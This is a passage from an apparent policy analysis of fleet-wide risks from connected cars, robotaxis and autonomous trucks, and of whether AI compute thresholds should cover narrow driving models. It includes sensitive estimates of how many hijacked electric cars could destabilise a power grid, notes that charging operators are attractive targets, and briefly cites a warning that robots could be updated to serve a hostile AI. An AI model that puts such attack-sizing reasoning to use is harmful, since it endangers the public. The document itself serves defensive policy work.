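Delay matters more if the attacker has to take over cars one by one. At the pace of the Kia takeovers, an intruder would control 180 cars after 90 minutes, or 180,000 by running 1,000 takeovers at once. An operator can therefore reduce the harm, even without noticing the intruder, by limiting how many vehicles one account can command in an hour.

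Splitting the fleet also helps. Vivek and colleagues suggest dividing a city's connected cars among 20 separate networks, each with 5% of the cars. They estimate that a breach of any one would have less than a 10% chance of breaking up Manhattan's street network. They add in their announcement that the risk would fall further if cars next to each other could not be hacked at the same time. The 20 networks would have to be truly separate, since networks that share a flaw or an administrator password might all fail together.

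### Charging together

Supply and demand on a power grid have to match from second to second. If many electric cars start charging at once, demand jumps and the grid's frequency falls. Automatic protection systems may then disconnect customers or power stations. If the cars all stop charging at once, the frequency rises, which can also cause equipment to shut off.

*Electric Vehicle Attack Impact on Power Grid Operation* (2021) simulated attacks on a grid using either household loads or electric vehicles, and found that the vehicles could do more damage. This is partly because chargers draw more reactive power, which moves back and forth without doing useful work and can lower the local voltage. An attacker who could estimate the grid's layout could cause more disruption with fewer cars. *Impact of Electric Vehicles Botnets on the Power Grid* (Khan, El-Saadany and colleagues, 2021) simulated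 an attacker who controlled both cars and fast chargers, and found that a sudden rise in demand could make transmission lines fail and lead to a power cut.

These results depend on the grid. *MaDEVIoT* (2023) models Manhattan's power network and notes that earlier studies mostly used generic test grids and generic charging data. It also cites work showing that an attacker needs to manipulate less demand during a storm or a technical fault.

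Continental Europe keeps enough reserve power to cover the sudden loss of 3 gigawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. By a rough calculation, adding that much demand would take about 430,000 cars on 7-kilowatt home chargers, or 20,000 on 150-kilowatt fast chargers. A smaller attack could still overload local lines. Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars would add 0.6 gigawatts if they all fast-charged at once, but they are spread across 15 metropolitan areas on several grids.

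A hijacked car also can't plug itself in, so an attacker could use only the cars that were already plugged in and not fully charged. If a car maker had a million electric vehicles on the road, that might be only a fraction of them. The companies that run public chargers may be a better target, because one breach would affect cars of every make.

If such an attack worked, it could kill more people than a traffic jam would. Epidemiologists estimated that the blackout of August 2003, which lasted about a day in New York, caused some 90 deaths in the city. That blackout had an ordinary technical cause, but one caused by cars would put people at similar risk. It would also knock out the traffic lights, which is what overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff in San Francisco.

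### Losing transport that people depend on

People can also be harmed when a fleet stops running. When California barred Waymo from its freeways, the company suspended paid freeway rides in every market the same day, according to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The harm was small because passengers could still take a Waymo on city streets or use another taxi. Wuhan's residents also had other ways to travel during the four months without Apollo Go.

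A fleet-wide stoppage does more harm when people have fewer other ways to travel. If robotaxis replaced most buses and taxis in a city, a long stoppage would leave people without cars unable to get to work or to dialysis appointments. Private cars and drivers from elsewhere could replace some of the lost service, but probably not within a few days.

Freight could be a bigger problem because everyone depends on it. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, told investors in September 2026 that it aims to have more than 30,000 trucks by 2030. It plans to have 200 by the end of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Aurora’s Driverless Ambition Meets Wall Street Shrug* (2026). Each truck covers more than 225,000 miles a year, over twice as many as a typical truck. At that rate, 30,000 trucks would drive about 6.8 billion miles a year, or 3% to 4% of what US tractor-trailers drive now.

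Aurora's finance chief, David Maday, calls its planned 30,000 autonomous trucks by 2030 relatively small because the four main truck makers build 250,000 to 300,000 trucks a year, according to Cadena 3's *Aurora planea tener 30,000 camiones autónomos para 2030, según su CFO* (2026). If 3% or 4% of national trucking capacity were lost, other hauliers could probably cover it at a higher price, but the share lost could be much larger on a few busy routes. Aurora also plans to sell its driving system to haulage companies as a subscription, so a supermarket that spread its deliveries over four companies might depend on Aurora's software for all four.

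People could drive many of these trucks by hand if the trucks still had cabs and enough drivers were available. A region with spare drivers might recover in days. After ten years of automation, many of those drivers would have found other work, so recovery could take longer.

A company may also stop its own fleet when it can't be sure the vehicles are safe. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline shut down a major fuel pipeline on the US East Coast after criminals attacked its business computers, although they had not taken over the pipeline itself. Petrol stations ran out of fuel within days. Consumer Watchdog compares such a shutdown to the grounding of US flights after 11 September 2001, and warns that making connected cars safe again after a mass attack could take months.

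Its proposed remedy is a switch, costing about 50 cents, with which drivers could disconnect their cars from the internet. This would let people use uninfected private cars while engineers fixed the maker's servers. The switch would not remove malicious software already in a car, and it would do little for robotaxis, which need a connection to get trips.

### When would the harm count as a catastrophe?

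*California SB 53* (2025), a state law on the most capable AI models, provides one yardstick. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. An earlier version of the bill set the number at 100 people, according to the California State Assembly.

The law would not cover most fleet failures, because it applies only when a frontier model does certain things. These include an autonomous cyberattack or murder, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The numbers are still a useful measure of size. For illustration only, the next table assumes that half the vehicles are moving, that each moving vehicle has a 1% chance of killing someone, and, in the last column, that there are four serious injuries for every death.

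| Fleet | Vehicles | Deaths | Deaths and serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, planned for the end of 2026 | 200 | 1 | 5 |
| Aurora, planned for the end of 2027 | 1,000 | 5 | 25 |
| Waymo, October 2026 | 4,000 | 20 | 100 |
| Waymo, reported plan for the end of 2027 | 20,000 | 100 | 500 |
| Aurora, target for 2030 | 30,000 | 150 | 750 |

On these assumptions, a fleet-wide failure would cause more than 50 deaths only in a fleet of more than 10,000 vehicles, but deaths and serious injuries combined would exceed 50 in a fleet of about 2,000. Waymo's fleet is already larger than that. If the chance of a death were 0.1% instead of 1%, Waymo's fleet would have to reach about 20,000 vehicles before the combined total exceeded 50.

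Assuming that half the trucks are moving is realistic for Aurora, since a truck that covers 225,000 miles a year at an average of 55 mph is moving about 47% of the time. But the assumed 1% chance of a death per moving truck may be too low. A fully loaded truck weighs about 36 tonnes, and at 65 mph it has about 90 times the kinetic energy of a car in a city. If the chance were 3%, 30,000 trucks would cause an expected 450 deaths. Growth on this scale is far from certain, and Aurora's shares fell by as much as 10% on the day it announced the target.

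An attacker could exceed the property threshold without hurting anyone. A malicious update that ruined a $1,000 control unit in each of a million cars would cause $1 billion in damage. Destroying a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis would exceed that amount only if each car cost more than $250,000. In a fleet of 30,000 trucks, an attacker would need to wreck about one in six if each truck and its cargo were together worth $200,000.

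## Does a narrow task make the risk of a large model contained?

Driverless cars and robots increasingly run on large learned models, and some AI laws apply only to models whose training compute, the total number of calculations used to train them, exceeds a threshold. These laws mainly target general models, such as those behind chatbots, that might help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. A model that can only drive a car could also cross the threshold, so lawmakers have to decide whether its narrow task justifies exempting it.

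### How compute thresholds work

Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used to train AI, can do about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which would take 10,000 of these chips about a year. Heim and Koessler estimate that this much computing costs roughly $70 million, not counting staff or earlier experiments. The European Union's main threshold is a tenth of California's.

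Lawmakers use training compute largely because it is easy to measure. A company can estimate it before training starts, and the owner of the data centre can check it without seeing the model. Compute is linked to risk only indirectly, because more compute usually means fewer errors in training, which usually means a more capable model, which can usually do more harm. None of these links is fully reliable, so Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk. They recommend it only as a first filter, after which tests of the model itself should determine what the company has to do. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also defends thresholds as an easy but imperfect way to spot models that deserve a closer look.

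When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier AI bill in 2024, he argued that smaller, specialised models could turn out to be as dangerous as the largest ones.

### What SB 53 and the EU rules cover

A threshold based only on compute would cover a large driving model. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The thresholds in SB 53 and the EU's AI Act apply only to general-purpose models.

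Under SB 53, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a frontier model must exceed the compute threshold and also be a foundation model. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model that only turns sensor readings into steering commands would fail at least the last two of these conditions, however much compute its training used.

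The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a similar test for a general-purpose model. The model must have been trained with more than 10²³ operations and be able to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. Models that do only one job don't count, even above that figure, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives transcription and weather forecasting as examples. The same reasoning would seem to exclude a model that only drives. The Act mostly leaves the safety of AI in cars to separate vehicle-approval law.

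The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from intruders.

| Model | SB 53 | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Can only drive, any amount of compute | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Controls a robot and generates language, 10²⁴ operations | Not covered | Probably covered, without the systemic-risk duties |
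| Controls a robot and generates language, above 10²⁶ operations | Probably covered | Probably covered, with the systemic-risk duties |

Robot models are harder to classify than driving models because many of them start from a general language model. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission treats the ability to generate language as a strong sign of generality. A robot might therefore fall under the EU rules only because it can chat, even though that ability doesn't increase the physical harm it can do.

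Open robot models are also fairly small. The language model inside OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on 2 trillion word fragments. That training took about 8 × 10²² operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per fragment. This is just below the EU's figure for a general-purpose model and less than a thousandth of SB 53's threshold.

The result can also depend on which training is included. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually adds about 1% more compute. But they mention a small robotics model, Swift, whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its main run, so their method would leave out about two-thirds of its training compute.

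### The case for exemption

A driving model can't write a computer virus or explain how to make a nerve agent. Compute thresholds exist largely to identify models that might have abilities like these, and testing a driving model for them would waste effort. The harm it can do comes from the vehicles it runs, which vehicle regulators already oversee.

Some of Heim and Koessler's reasoning supports exempting driving or robot models, though they don't argue for this themselves. They say a threshold for a specialised field makes sense only if more compute means more risk in that field and the threshold covers few enough companies to be practical. For risks that come from how people use a model, they think the rules should usually depend on the type of use, and driving would be an obvious example.

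More compute might make a driving model safer. Heim and Koessler point out that more capable models are generally more accurate and robust, which makes accidents less likely even as the potential for misuse grows. They say nobody can yet tell which effect is larger overall. If a model can only drive, extra capability probably adds little potential for misuse, so the larger model may well be safer. A compute threshold could then give a company a reason to deploy a smaller, less safe model.

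In the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) consider specialised robots less dangerous than general ones because an intruder can do less with a hacked Roomba vacuum, for example, than with a hacked humanoid. They want designers to give each robot only the sensors, strength and computing power its task requires. Exempting narrow models could encourage such designs, since a company could avoid extra rules by keeping its robot simple.

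Another layer of rules could also cause confusion. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) report in *Embodied AI* that two EU laws already conflict on how long companies must keep a robot's safety records. The Machinery Regulation requires a year, while the AI Act requires at least six months.

### What a narrow task does not limit

Most of the case for exemption is about what one machine can do. If each car can do at most harm h, a fleet of N cars can do at most N × h. A narrow task limits h, but the fleet's maximum harm still rises with every car the company adds.

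A software update can also give a vehicle or robot a broader task. Vermeer and colleagues warn that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. Their worst cases involve artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and they acknowledge that experts disagree about when it might arrive. But a maker, or an intruder with the maker's signing keys, can already replace a narrow model with a different one.

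Hardware limits a robot more reliably than software does, because a software update can't add hands to a robot vacuum, but it could give a humanoid that only folds laundry new uses for the hands it has. An exemption for machines with narrow hardware is therefore easier to defend than one for machines with narrow software. Vermeer and colleagues add that a robot is less useful to an intruder if its onboard computer can't run a large model. This helps only if the intruder can't run the model elsewhere and send commands to the robot.

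Older safety standards for robots relied on physical limits. The Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* explains that engineers could map a robot arm's path and put a cage or a laser tripwire around it. The Machinery Regulation also says a machine must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space", but a bad update could let it do so if only software enforces that limit.

Vehicle regulators look beyond the single car to some extent, through recalls and Europe's checks on how makers manage cybersecurity and updates. But a test on a few cars can't show what happens when 800 cars need help at once.

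Perlo and colleagues find the rules on monitoring robots after their sale unclear. They ask whether the Machinery Regulation's requirement that it always be possible to correct a machine to keep it safe means intervening while it moves or sending it a new model over the air, and whether the user, the government or a private body should do the monitoring. Their main remedy is mandatory testing and certification before a robot goes into use, with different requirements for a driverless limousine than for a child's toy. Such checks might catch a bad driving model, but they could easily miss a weakness in the servers that all the cars depend on. Perlo and colleagues mention failures of many machines only briefly, for example when they imagine a swarm of robots that gets jammed and runs people over while trying to free itself.

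### Capability and deployment

Supporters of an exemption can point out that a driving model can do only a few kinds of things. The case against an exemption depends on how many machines run the model and how much people rely on them. Training compute is a loose measure of what a model can do, but it doesn't directly measure how widely the model is used or relied on, because a company can copy a trained model for almost nothing.

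Heim and Koessler argue that people tend to use more capable models more widely, which would link compute indirectly to deployment. The link is probably weaker for cars than for chatbots, because the number of cars depends on factories, permits and prices, and the model has to be small enough to run on the car's own computer.

The next table compares two imaginary driving models. We assume that an intruder controls every car and that each moving car has a 1% chance of killing someone.

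| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²³ operations | 2 × 10²⁶ operations |
| Cars | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Cars moving at the time | 100,000 | 50 |
| Expected deaths | 1,000 | 0.5 |

A rule based only on compute would apply to the large model but not the small one. For the large model's cars to kill as many people as the small model could, each of the 50 moving cars would have to kill 20. This comparison covers only harm done by the cars. If the large model could also write malicious software, it could be very dangerous without any cars.

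Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model can pose systemic risk through its capabilities or its reach, meaning how widely it is used. The Act presumes a large impact on the EU market if a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure reach in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the European Commission's research centre. They argue that some risks, such as the effects of bias, arise when many people use a model, even if its capabilities are ordinary.

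This reasoning fits vehicle fleets well, but the provision covers only general-purpose models. Counting business users would also work badly for robotaxis, because a company that builds its own driving model may be its only business user.

Neither SB 53 nor the EU rules seem likely to cover narrow models soon. The California Legislature wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might need further legislation, but it meant only foundation models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspections of AI companies, also excludes narrow systems from its main definition, though it suggests that separate thresholds for particular kinds of risk could bring some of them into scope.

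### Triggers that track a fleet

Regulators could instead base oversight on the fleet. The table compares four possible triggers by some of the qualities Heim and Koessler look for in a threshold.

| Trigger | What it tracks | When a regulator can know it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of machines that share software or servers | How many could fail together | As the fleet grows | Treats a vacuum like a truck |
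| Remote control of motion | Whether an intruder could move the machines | At the design stage | Covers most connected robots |
| Share of a city's transport | How much people depend on the fleet | After launch | Requires data on everyone's trips |
| Time needed to isolate the fleet | How long an intruder or a bad command can keep reaching machines | After a drill | Companies can prepare for the drill |

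The number of machines is the easiest to measure, and Waymo already reports it in its recall notices. The EU similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there to assess their systemic risks. A company might try to stay under the threshold by splitting its fleet among subsidiaries. To prevent this, a regulator could count together all machines that use the same servers or accept software signed with the same keys. It could also set a lower threshold for cars than for robot vacuums.

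Whether a machine's motion can be controlled remotely depends on its design, so the maker could answer that question before selling any. The answer should be yes if the maker can replace the steering software over the air, even if nobody can steer the car in real time. Vermeer and colleagues suggest banning wireless connections to mobile robots except from authorised sources. They also suggest requiring a secure link through which a human could direct a malfunctioning or hijacked robot away from danger. But an intruder who got into that link would have the control the ban is meant to prevent.

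A small fleet can be vital in a small place, so its share of local transport matters. Suppose 500 robotaxis each make 25 trips a day. They would provide 12.5% of trips in a town with 100,000 daily trips, but only 0.4% in a city with 3 million. A regulator could require a backup plan in the town but not in the city. The share is a poor measure of the danger from hijacking, since an intruder could do as much harm with the 500 cars in either place.

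The time needed to isolate a fleet can matter more than its size. If an intruder takes over 1,000 cars a minute, a company that cuts the connection after five minutes loses control of 5,000 of its 100,000 cars, while a company with only 10,000 cars loses all of them if it takes an hour. Vermeer and colleagues also suggest that robots should accept updates only at authorised wired charging stations. If each robot charged at a different time of day, the maker could have hours to notice a malicious update before it reached the whole fleet, but urgent fixes would also take hours to reach every robot.

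A drill would have to measure both how fast the company can cut off its vehicles and where they end up. Robotaxis that lose their connection may stop in traffic, so isolating a fleet could itself block a city. Vermeer and colleagues want machines to have a safe shutdown mode that prioritizes avoiding people, then avoiding critical infrastructure, then reaching a safe place to wait for repair. Even a quick and orderly shutdown would not stop malicious software already in the vehicles.

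The best first filter would combine the number of machines with whether their motion can be controlled remotely, because a regulator can check both from documents. A drill costs more, so it would make sense only for fleets that the filter selects. A company that did well in the drill could face lighter duties. The AI Act similarly lets a developer show that a model above the compute threshold poses no systemic risk.
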